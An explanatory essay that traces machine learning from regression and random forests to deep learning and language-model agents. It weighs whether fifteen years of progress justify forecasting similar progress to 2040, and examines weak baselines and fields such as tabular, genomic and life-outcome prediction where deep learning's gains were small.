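# Extrapolating AI progress from 2010 to 2025: what the shift from linear models to deep learning shows

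## Regression, random forests and deep learning: what changed between 2010 and 2025

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rule for a task from examples, rather than following rules written by a person, as older programs did. In the common account, practitioners around 2010 relied on regression, random forests and similar methods, and by 2025 deep learning had replaced them in most of what people call AI. Commentators often cite this change to argue that the next fifteen years will bring at least as much progress. Their argument is a trend extrapolation, a forecast made by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Judging it requires knowing what the methods do and how they differ.

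Most of the differences show up in one small task, deciding whether a photo shows a cat. In 2007, *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues) proposed using this task to keep automated programs off websites. A visitor had to pick out the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under thirty seconds, and the designers expected computers to fail almost always. In effect they had made a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

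### Hand-made features: the weighted sum and the forest

To a computer a photo is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Before 2010 an engineer would usually first write code that boiled these numbers down to a short list of measurements, or features, such as how much of the picture has a fur-like texture and how pointed the outlines are. Logistic regression then turns the features x₁ to xₙ into a probability p that the photo shows a cat:

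p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w set how much each feature counts, and b is a constant. Suppose the texture feature is 0.6 with a weight of 2, the outline feature is 0.8 with a weight of 4, and b is −3. Then z is 1.4 and p is about 0.80, so the program labels the photo "cat". Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the probabilities fit a collection of labelled photos as closely as possible. Logistic regression is a linear model, meaning it predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a price, is another.

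The weighted sum is easy to fit, but it cannot adjust a feature's weight to its context. A pointed outline raises z by the same amount whether the rest of the picture suggests an animal or a church roof. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed deep learning, explain that a linear classifier can only divide the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary. They give the example of telling a Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf, from an actual wolf. Two photos of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may have nearly the same ones. A linear model on raw pixels cannot sort these photos correctly, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the features it is given.

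A random forest combines the same features more flexibly. It is made of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the texture value is above 0.4, and if it is, the next might be whether the outline value is above 0.7. Each chain ends in an answer. Because later questions depend on earlier ones, a tree can use a pointed outline when there is fur and ignore it otherwise. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training examples. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, therefore grew many trees, each on a random draw from the training set, and allowed each question to use only a few randomly chosen features. The forest's answer is the one that most trees give. In one of Breiman's tests, which was to recognize printed letters from 16 features, single trees were wrong on 19.8% of cases and the forest on 3.5%.

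Voting helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s². Here s is the strength of the trees, roughly how far votes for the right answer outnumber votes for the most popular wrong one, and ρ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is loose, but it explains why forests use deliberate randomness, which lowers ρ but also lowers s somewhat.

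In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), Golle told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy per photo, using hand-made colour and texture features. Golle used support vector machines, another standard classifier of the period, rather than either of the two methods above. At that accuracy, a program gets all twelve photos in the test right about one time in ten. This was far below what people could do, but it was enough to worry a website's owner, since the test's designers had estimated that machine vision would succeed only 0.2% of the time.

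### Features that the network learns

A deep network receives the pixels themselves. It consists of layers of units, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Without this function, the stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes units that typically use the formula given above for logistic regression. Later networks mostly use max(0, z), which replaces every negative sum with zero.

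Nobody tells the network which features to compute. Training starts from random weights, and the program then repeats one procedure, gradient descent:

1. It runs a few labelled photos through the network and measures the error C between the outputs and the labels.
2. It calculates, for every weight w, how much C would change if w rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, yields all of them in one pass from the output back to the input.
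3. It moves every weight a small step against its slope: the new w is w − ε · ∂C/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step.

After enough repetitions, the layers learn useful features. LeCun and colleagues describe a typical image network in which units in the first layer respond to edges, those in the second to arrangements of edges, and those in later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects. Networks can learn such features without labels. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recounts how Google researchers trained a large network on unlabeled random frames from YouTube videos and found single units that responded to cats or human faces.

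By early 2014, the problem of telling cats from dogs in photos was largely solved. Pierre Sermanet won a contest on the competition website Kaggle with a deep network that classified 98.9% of the photos correctly, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). If Asirra's photos were equally hard, the network would pass the twelve-photo test almost nine times in ten.

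Other entries help to show that most of the improvement came from features learned by deep networks. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes an entry that finished eighth of 215 using linear models, with a neural network as a small addition, all working on features extracted with pretrained deep networks. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* reports that plain logistic regression on features of this kind also scored 98.9%, though on a test set that Microsoft had split off itself, not the contest's. Linear models could therefore almost match the winner once they had better inputs. The final layer of a deep classifier is in any case little more than a weighted sum of learned features.

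### Why data and computing power favour the deep network

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, describes a pattern that practitioners knew well. As training data grows, logistic regression improves and then plateaus, a small neural network does slightly better, and larger networks continue to improve. The main reason is capacity. A logistic regression on twenty features has 21 adjustable numbers, so a few thousand photos are enough to estimate them, and the next million hardly change them. A random forest can use more data by growing deeper trees, but it cannot recover information that the features leave out. Adding trees also stops helping because, as Breiman showed, the error settles at a limit. A network can always be given more units and layers, and it can then use extra data to learn the features as well as the final decision. This advantage disappears when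 there is little data. Ng writes that with 20 training examples, the design of the features matters more than the choice of algorithm.

Ng's account is a rule of thumb, but Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues measured the plateau in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015). They collected about ten times the usual number of training examples for eleven kinds of object, including nearly 14,000 labelled cats instead of about 1,100. They then trained the standard detectors of the day, which were sets of linear templates on hand-made features that record the direction of edges. Performance levelled off at around ten templates with a hundred examples each. A model that let its templates share parts did significantly better on the same features, so the older models were limited by their structure as well as by their hand-made features.

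For deep networks, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured the corresponding curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. With a training set of m examples, the error of a network of fixed size followed

error = α · m^β + γ

where α and γ are constants and β is negative. The first term shrinks as data grows, while γ is the error that remains once the network has exhausted its capacity. A fixed network therefore has its plateau as well. When the researchers enlarged the network along with the data, this plateau receded and the error continued to fall as a power of m, down to whatever error the task itself makes unavoidable. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) contains a similar finding for object detection, where performance rose with the logarithm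 of the number of training images, from 10 million to 300 million.

Accuracy improves steadily with more training data, but large gains require far more of it. For machine translation, Hestness and colleagues found that β, the exponent relating error to the amount of data, was about −0.128. At that rate, ten times the data cuts the error by roughly a quarter, and halving the error takes about 225 times the data. The network must grow too, so the computation required rises faster than the amount of data. Deep learning thus let researchers keep improving accuracy by spending more money and using more hardware, which the older methods allowed only up to a point.

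### From speech recognition to agents

Neural networks were an old idea by 2010. Researchers had worked out backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of the field had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training them with 64 processors in parallel, and now thinks they needed about a million times the computing power available then. Gao's *A brief history of deep learning* lists four reasons Geoffrey Hinton gave for the delay. Two concern scale: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow. The other two are that researchers chose poor starting weights and used the wrong non-linear function.

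Speech recognition changed first, between 2009 and 2012. Researchers compare a new method with a baseline, which is a simpler or older method. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives logistic regression as a possible baseline for a deep model. In speech, the baseline was the Gaussian mixture model, a different and highly tuned statistical model. On Switchboard, a public transcription benchmark, it got 27.4% of words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech. Hinton and colleagues report 18.5% for a deep network trained on the same 309 hours. The older approach reached that level only with about 2,000 hours of speech and several further refinements. In vision, the turning point was 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

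In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the transformer, a new network design for translating text. Earlier networks processed a sentence word by word, so each step could not start until the previous one had finished. The transformer processes all the words of its input at once during training. A mechanism called attention computes a weighted mix of information from the other words for each word. The transformer beat the best earlier translation systems and took much less time to train, because many processors could share the work.

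Transformers made large language models practical, which are networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous collections of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presents eight of them, from 125 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3, each trained on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at six operations per weight per token. By that rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest model.

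As these models grew, the way people could use them changed. A cat classifier needs labelled photos and answers only one question, whereas GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a description and a handful of examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-weight model that preceded it. On some tasks, but not all, GPT-3 beat models trained only for that task.

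Developers later built on the same foundation. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In September 2024 it introduced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering and so uses more computing power on harder questions. By 2026 companies were widely using such models in agents. An agent repeatedly runs a model, carries out the actions it proposes, such as editing a file or searching the web, and returns the results to the model until the task is done.

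In late 2026 the strongest agents often complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

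## The argument from the last fifteen years and its five premises

People who point from the cat classifiers of 2008 to today's agents, and then onward to 2040, usually leave most of their argument unstated. In full, it goes like this:

1. In 2010 the state of the art in machine learning was regression, random forests and similar methods.
2. The systems of 2025 are very far ahead of those methods on a meaningful scale.
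3. The gain came as a continuing trend, not as a single switch from one method to another.
4. Whatever caused the trend will go on.
5. Fifteen years of data can support a forecast of similar length.

Therefore the next fifteen years will bring as much progress as the last fifteen, or more.

This is the rate version of the argument, because it extrapolates a rate of progress. Let P(t) be the level of AI in year t on the scale that premise 2 requires. If P rose by a steady amount b each year, it rose by 15b in the fifteen years to 2025, and if b stays the same, it will rise by another 15b by 2040. Justifying the words "or more" also requires a reason to expect b to grow, such as AI systems doing a rising share of AI research.

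An error in the baseline weakens the argument least. If the best systems of 2010 were better than regression and random forests, then b is smaller than it looks, and the next fifteen years will bring less progress than people expect, though still as much as the last fifteen did. An error about the trend is more serious. Most of the improvement on cat photos between 2008 and 2014 came from replacing hand-made features with learned ones, which researchers can do only once. If all the progress since 2010 were of this kind, b would fall to zero once the replacement was complete.

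The cat photos also show why the scale matters. Golle's 2008 program misjudged 17.3% of photos, and the winning network of 2014 misjudged 1.1%. If the two test sets were equally hard, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points and the error rate fell about sixteenfold. Accuracy can't rise another 16 points from 98.9%, but the error rate could fall sixteenfold again, to roughly 0.07%, though that would be difficult.

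Nothing about AI makes fifteen years a natural length for a forecast; planners tend to look ahead about as far as they look back. Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls leading a panel with roughly this task: reviewing fifteen years of AI and projecting the next fifteen for a report published in 2016. Looking fifteen years ahead again, Stone expects people to remain better than robots at soccer and makes much the same forecast for household robots as a decade earlier. Stone thinks AI is more likely to master games and online tasks. These forecasts treat each field separately and do not multiply a past rate by fifteen, so someone can use equal windows without accepting the rate version.

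### A weaker version, from surprise

A more cautious argument starts from the same history. AI changed enormously between 2010 and 2025, and few people who knew the field in 2010 expected it. So even informed forecasts of AI fifteen years ahead can be badly wrong, and anyone forecasting 2040 should allow for a wide range of outcomes.

This surprise version of the argument needs only the 2010 baseline, the size of the gain and the fact that most experts did not foresee it. It does not require fitting a curve, and it holds whether the gain was gradual or sudden and whether or not its causes continue, because it concerns how wrong forecasters can be. One missed forecast is weak evidence for exactly how wide a range of predictions should be, but it is a good reason to distrust a narrow range.

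The conclusion is also weaker, and it allows for slow progress as well as fast. Forecasters in 2010 guessed too low, but earlier ones had guessed too high. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in the 1970s expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

Carlini, a computer scientist, makes the surprise version of the argument from personal experience. Until about 2021 Carlini regarded language models as toys with no practical use, and now finds them extremely useful at work. Carlini concludes that forecasts should have wide error bars. Models might outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work in three to five years, or they might be only cheaper and somewhat better after five. Carlini expects something in between but rules out neither.

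Carlini's example for the slow case is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Within another five years the share had halved, and no one walked on the moon for at least five decades after 1972. Carlini sees a parallel in language models, whose progress has also depended on fast-growing budgets.

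### Who argues which version

Writers often mix the two versions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) remarks that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that almost nobody would have predicted that deep learning would displace the alternatives throughout machine learning within ten years. Andrew Ng likewise recalls in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that scaling up deep learning was a controversial idea fifteen years earlier. Taken alone, the remark about the conference room supports only the surprise version.

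Gwern argues, however, that the decade was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and concluded that affordable machines would rival the human brain in the 2020s. He also held that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because it lacked computing power. His rate argument was about hardware, but someone in 2010 who had instead extrapolated the trend in what AI systems could do would have had little reason to expect the decade that followed. Gwern's history therefore supports extrapolation only for someone who already knows which trend to extrapolate.

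Benjamin Todd's case for AGI by 2030 extrapolates growth rates over a much shorter period. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Writing in early 2025, Todd estimated that developers were using about four times as much computing power for training each year, and that better algorithms were making each operation about three times as effective. Together, these increase effective computing power twelvefold a year. Todd projected this growth and recent benchmark results forward to about 2028. Because Todd expects the growth to meet limits around 2030, the case doesn't support extrapolating the same rate over fifteen years.

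*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closer to the full rate version. Alexander holds that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from the current scaling of language models, even if they cannot reach AGI. If they stall, he expects a new method to take over where they stopped and progress at the same speed, so the change of method would be part of the trend. He also estimates the wait for another change as large as deep learning. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, sixteen years before the post, so his median estimate is another sixteen years, with a one in four chance that the change comes within about five.

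In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) reaches the rate version's conclusion but rejects its usual method. Erdil argues that AI should "by default" change as much in the next decade as in the last. As evidence, Erdil cites a list of AI's abilities that Ng published in 2016, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which stood out by 2025. Erdil concludes that a forecaster looking more than a few years ahead should not start from AI's present abilities or even their rate of improvement, since much of the change will come in tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. This default is itself an extrapolation, however, because it assumes that new abilities will keep appearing about as often as before, and the 2016 list can provide evidence from only one period.

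### Does a trend need a known cause?

Every rate argument faces the objection that nobody can tell whether a trend will continue without knowing what produced it. One participant in the online discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism", and gives the example of revenue at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Annualized revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300. Another 300-fold rise would bring it to $9 trillion in 2029, and one more to $2,700 trillion in 2032, about 24 times the present output of the world economy. Working out where growth must slow requires knowing what revenue is and who pays it, which the growth figures don't show.

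The same participant quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who said in his talk *A new way to explain explanation* (2009) that anyone who is told a trend will continue, without a firm account of its cause, is "being told a wizard did it". Deutsch gives a deeper reason in Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*. The future depends partly on knowledge that people do not have yet, and they cannot predict that knowledge without already having it. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, and even a forecaster who had been told about it would have gone wrong by missing the later movement against it.

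Deutsch's point counts against forecasts of particular discoveries more than against forecasts of an overall rate. Moravec did not need to know the design of future chips to extrapolate the price of computing. Similarly, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that some forecasts of when a machine would beat the best human chess player were too pessimistic, although chess programs had improved steadily for two decades. People who extended the trend got almost exactly the right year, 1997. MIRI adds that forecasting human-level AI this way would require a measure that is both predictable and certain to indicate human-level AI once it reaches a known level, and it knew of none. Unlike chess, general progress in AI has no rating scale and no fixed opponent to beat.

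Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, replies to people who answer every steep curve by saying that exponential growth must end. It collects more cases in which extrapolating the trend worked better than predicting a slowdown, even though reasons to expect a slowdown were easy to find. Official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations forecasters made the same mistake about falling birth rates. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, a business school, predicted slower growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and the next model released beat the prediction.

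Alexander chose these cases because the trend survived, so they cannot show how often trends survive in general. The same post also includes a trend that ended, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engines, each taking over as the last reached its limit, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best basis for a forecast. For someone who has no such understanding, the post recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the form that matches Alexander's figures, a trend that is *a* years old will end within the next *t* years with probability

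t / (a + t)

Alexander counts the present period of scaling from 2019 and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, which is 2/(7 + 2). By the same formula, a trend that began in 2019 has about a 32% chance of lasting fifteen more years, as the fifteen-year argument requires, and one that began in 2010 has about a 52% chance. The rate version therefore has roughly even odds at best, even by its defenders' own rule, and the odds depend heavily on the chosen start date.

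A participant in the same online discussion rejects the rule altogether, pointing out that comedians coined it as a rule of thumb for how long shows would run. The participant adds that the rule fails for share prices, since buying the stocks that rose most over the past three years does not reliably beat the market, and that a driver who has covered 100 metres and sees a wall 10 metres ahead would not expect to cover another 100. The wall is a poor counterexample, because Alexander offers the rule only to people who know nothing about what lies ahead. Share prices are a better counterexample, because they show that a long rise need not help predict what comes next. The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, whereas people tend to ask how long AI progress will last when it has been unusually fast.

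Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Alexander wants anyone who says that AI will never reach some level to supply a model or accept the default. Carlini is unsure who bears the burden when a trend has held across six orders of magnitude and someone predicts three more. But confident forecasts of a halt and of fifteen more years at the same rate both go beyond the data, and each needs a reason. In the rate version of the argument, that reason has to come from premise 4.

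Hestness and colleagues found that error falls as a power of the amount of training data when the network grows too, and companies have kept paying for more data and larger networks. This explains much of AI's past improvement. But the explanation depends on a scaling law, and as Alexander concedes, forecasters do not know why such laws hold or whether they might stop holding.

Erdil tries to avoid the difficulty by starting from the human brain. If a brain can do a task, a neural network should be able to do it with about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10²⁴ operations of training, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil thinks developers already have everything but the algorithm for most tasks. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while people have so far used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. Erdil treats every power of ten between the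 present total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one at which the search succeeds. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers above 10³⁰, which gives a chance of about 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but considers the result too low because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate does not depend on any trend in AI's abilities, but it does depend on a trend in computing and on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely.

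## Was the 2010 baseline really regression and random forests?

Regression and random forests were more typical of ordinary data analysis in 2010 than of frontier research. Web companies used logistic regression to predict which advertisements people would click, because they could retrain it every day and get predictions quickly. Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera released in November 2010, used a random forest to identify which part of the body each pixel showed. But the best systems for vision, speech, translation, board games and question answering relied mainly on other methods.

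### What led each field around 2010

The winners of the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, fed hand-made features to support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists SIFT and HOG, two standard recipes for hand-made image features, among the hand-designed components that learned ones later replaced.

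Speech recognizers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a hidden sequence of sounds and look for the sequence most likely to have produced the recording. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each slice of audio matched each sound. The deep networks that changed the field around 2010 at first replaced only the Gaussian mixture model.

Google and others translated text with phrase-based statistical systems, which learned a table of short phrases and their translations from millions of human-translated sentences. To translate a new sentence, these systems searched for the combination of phrases with the best weighted total of scores for accuracy, word order and fluency. In Go, the leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of partly random games from a position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. These programs played like good amateurs.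 One of them, MoGo, beat a professional in 2008, but only with a nine-stone head start.

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers and ran more than a hundred scoring routines on each. It then used logistic regression to turn the scores into a probability that the answer was right. So a frontier system did use regression, but as the last step in a large hand-built process, and the earlier steps took most of the engineering and accounted for much of the accuracy.

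Neural networks were also in everyday use. LeCun and colleagues recall that by the end of the 1990s, one neural network system was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States. By 2010, the best networks misread only about 0.4% of images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The right baseline for reading digits is therefore a neural network that already had little room to improve.

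### Comparing like with like

Comparing regression in 2010 with the systems of 2025 changes both the year and the kind of user. An analyst in 2010 worked alone on one computer with free software, while IBM's Watson ran on 90 servers. The largest models of 2025 needed far more hardware than Watson, as well as large teams. Some of the apparent progress is therefore the difference between an analyst and a laboratory, which was already large in 2010.

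A fair comparison keeps the task fixed and compares either the best systems or the ordinary tools of each year. For question answering, the best systems would be Watson and a current language model. For predicting which customers will leave, the ordinary tools would be logistic regression or a random forest and whatever analysts used in 2025. That was often gradient-boosted trees, a method closely related to random forests in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

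The comparison also depends on the amount of training data. On Switchboard, the deep network clearly beat the older method when both were trained on the same data, so it made better use of that data. But it only matched the best older system, which was trained on far more speech. The second comparison measures progress in the state of the art.

The lopsided comparison does capture real progress in access and price. In 2010 no ordinary analyst could use Watson, whereas by 2025 anyone could use a frontier model for a small fee. This progress is in addition to improvements in what the best systems can do.

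### Tables of data, where the shift came late

Most business and medical data come as tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each feature. Deep learning took much longer to win on this kind of data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared random forests and two kinds of boosted trees with four deep networks on 45 datasets. It capped the main training sets at 10,000 rows and tried about 400 settings of each model on each dataset. The trees were ahead however many settings the researchers allowed, and also trained faster.

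Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed out abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, the trees became much less accurate, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. This suggests that real tables contain sharp thresholds that trees capture and networks tend to blur. Useless columns also hurt simple networks more than they hurt trees. But the test provides little evidence about linear models, because the researchers had removed datasets on which a plain regression came within 5% of both a deep network and boosted trees.

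In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer for tables, beat boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. They trained it once to fill in hidden labels, using about 100 million artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the rest in a single pass, with no further training. They tested it on 57 real datasets. On the classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. Its average score after tuning was 0.952, against 0.822 for CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees. These scores are scaled so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a small difference in accuracy can look large.

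*TabArena* (2025), a later comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that deep learning performed as well as boosted trees or better on small and medium-sized tables. In *Beyond IID* (2026), researchers from several universities and Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN, chose 142 harder datasets from 1,128 candidates. TabPFN and similar models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model must predict for new groups, such as a hospital absent from its training data.

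By September 2026 the newest version had narrowed those gaps. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that the model ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena and first overall on the harder collection. Combinations of tuned conventional networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and large tables. The company's earlier report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), says boosted trees lost their lead on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks in 2025. That was about thirteen years after deep learning's breakthrough in vision.

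In clinical prediction, this may matter little to a user. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, ran TabPFN 2.5 and twelve established models on twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. TabPFN beat the best established model on two tasks and lost on ten. The measure was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and most differences were within 0.02. TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times as long.

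The test somewhat favoured the older methods, because Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN with whichever of the twelve had done best on each task, and because TabPFN could not make full use of the largest patient groups. But the 21 earlier clinical comparisons they list are evenly divided too, with seven favouring TabPFN, seven favouring established methods and seven giving mixed results.

### Gene perturbations

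Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down and measure how every other gene in the cell responds. A model that predicted the response would save many experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, trained on data from millions of single cells so that they could be adapted to many tasks.

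Their main dataset covered 100 genes that biologists had activated one at a time and 124 pairs that they had activated together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then asked them to predict the other half. They repeated this with five random splits. Their simplest serious baseline adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity in unaltered cells

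This formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. By design, it cannot find pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum. The researchers therefore tested the models separately on such interactions, and none beat a baseline that always predicts no change from unaltered cells. For single genes missing from the training data, no deep model consistently beat a small linear model or a prediction of the average response. Only a linear model trained on perturbations in another type of cell did consistently better.

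Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the deep models to check their code, which makes an unfair set-up less likely. They also point out that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Other groups reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep models with a simple method, and *Systema* found simple averages about as good as existing models across ten datasets.

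More recent work is less one-sided. *VCBench* (2026) notes that deep learning can show advantages on measures that focus on what is specific to each perturbation. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) states that rankings change with the choice of genes, data split and measure. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". These results show that adopting deep learning does not guarantee an advance, but they cannot show how much the field has improved since 2010, because the experiments that produce such data did not exist then.

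### Life outcomes

Predicting what will happen to a person has been harder still. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse.

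Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected error of a prediction f(X) for an outcome Y into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part is the variation among people whose recorded features X are identical, and no algorithm can reduce it without new information. The second part is the model's error in estimating the average for such people, which better methods or more data can reduce. The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find sources of the first part. One girl's grades collapsed after her father died, which happened after the last survey the models could use.

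Later tests at much larger scale gave similar results. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. They did not test TabPFN or similar models.

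Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) included newer methods and far more data in *Births are difficult to predict*. They organized a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years, and for part of it teams could train on population records of about four million people. Entries were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. Boosted trees won with 0.59, while a transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. The researchers simulated chance in conception and pregnancy and estimated that it would limit even an ideal model to between 0.88 and 0.96. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore has other causes, such as missing information or other kinds of chance. More records of the same kind would probably not help much, since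 the winning model improved only marginally when trained on more than about 100,000 people.

### How weak baselines inflate progress

The winner of the Dutch contest's survey-based part scored 0.76. That is three times the score of a regression on age, family situation and education, but only 19% above a regression on whether people said they intended to have a child. Similarly, in the American data, the best model of height at age fifteen had an R² of 0.62, well above the 0.33 of a regression that used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added height at age nine to the regression, it also reached 0.62, so the apparent advantage of machine learning had come from a poor choice of baseline.

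McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common weak baselines are in research that tries to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. They considered a comparison fair only if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The standard method also had to be an efficient one. Of the 76 papers they reviewed that reported beating standard methods, 60 broke at least one of these rules.

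McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results against stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method won. One neural network, reported as a thousand times faster, was still ahead, but only by a factor of seven. Another went from 12 times faster to at least 35 times slower. The arithmetic is simple:

reported speed-up = true speed-up × (time of weak baseline / time of strong baseline)

The last factor was about 140 for the network that stayed ahead. The same multiplication overstates progress since 2010 if we measure from an analyst's regression instead of the best system available that year.

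Selective reporting makes the problem worse. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 others on a type of network that experts know to be slower than standard solvers. Relative speed appeared in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second's. Their evidence covers only fluid equations and papers up to April 2023, so the 79% failure rate may not hold elsewhere.

### The gains in language, vision and code

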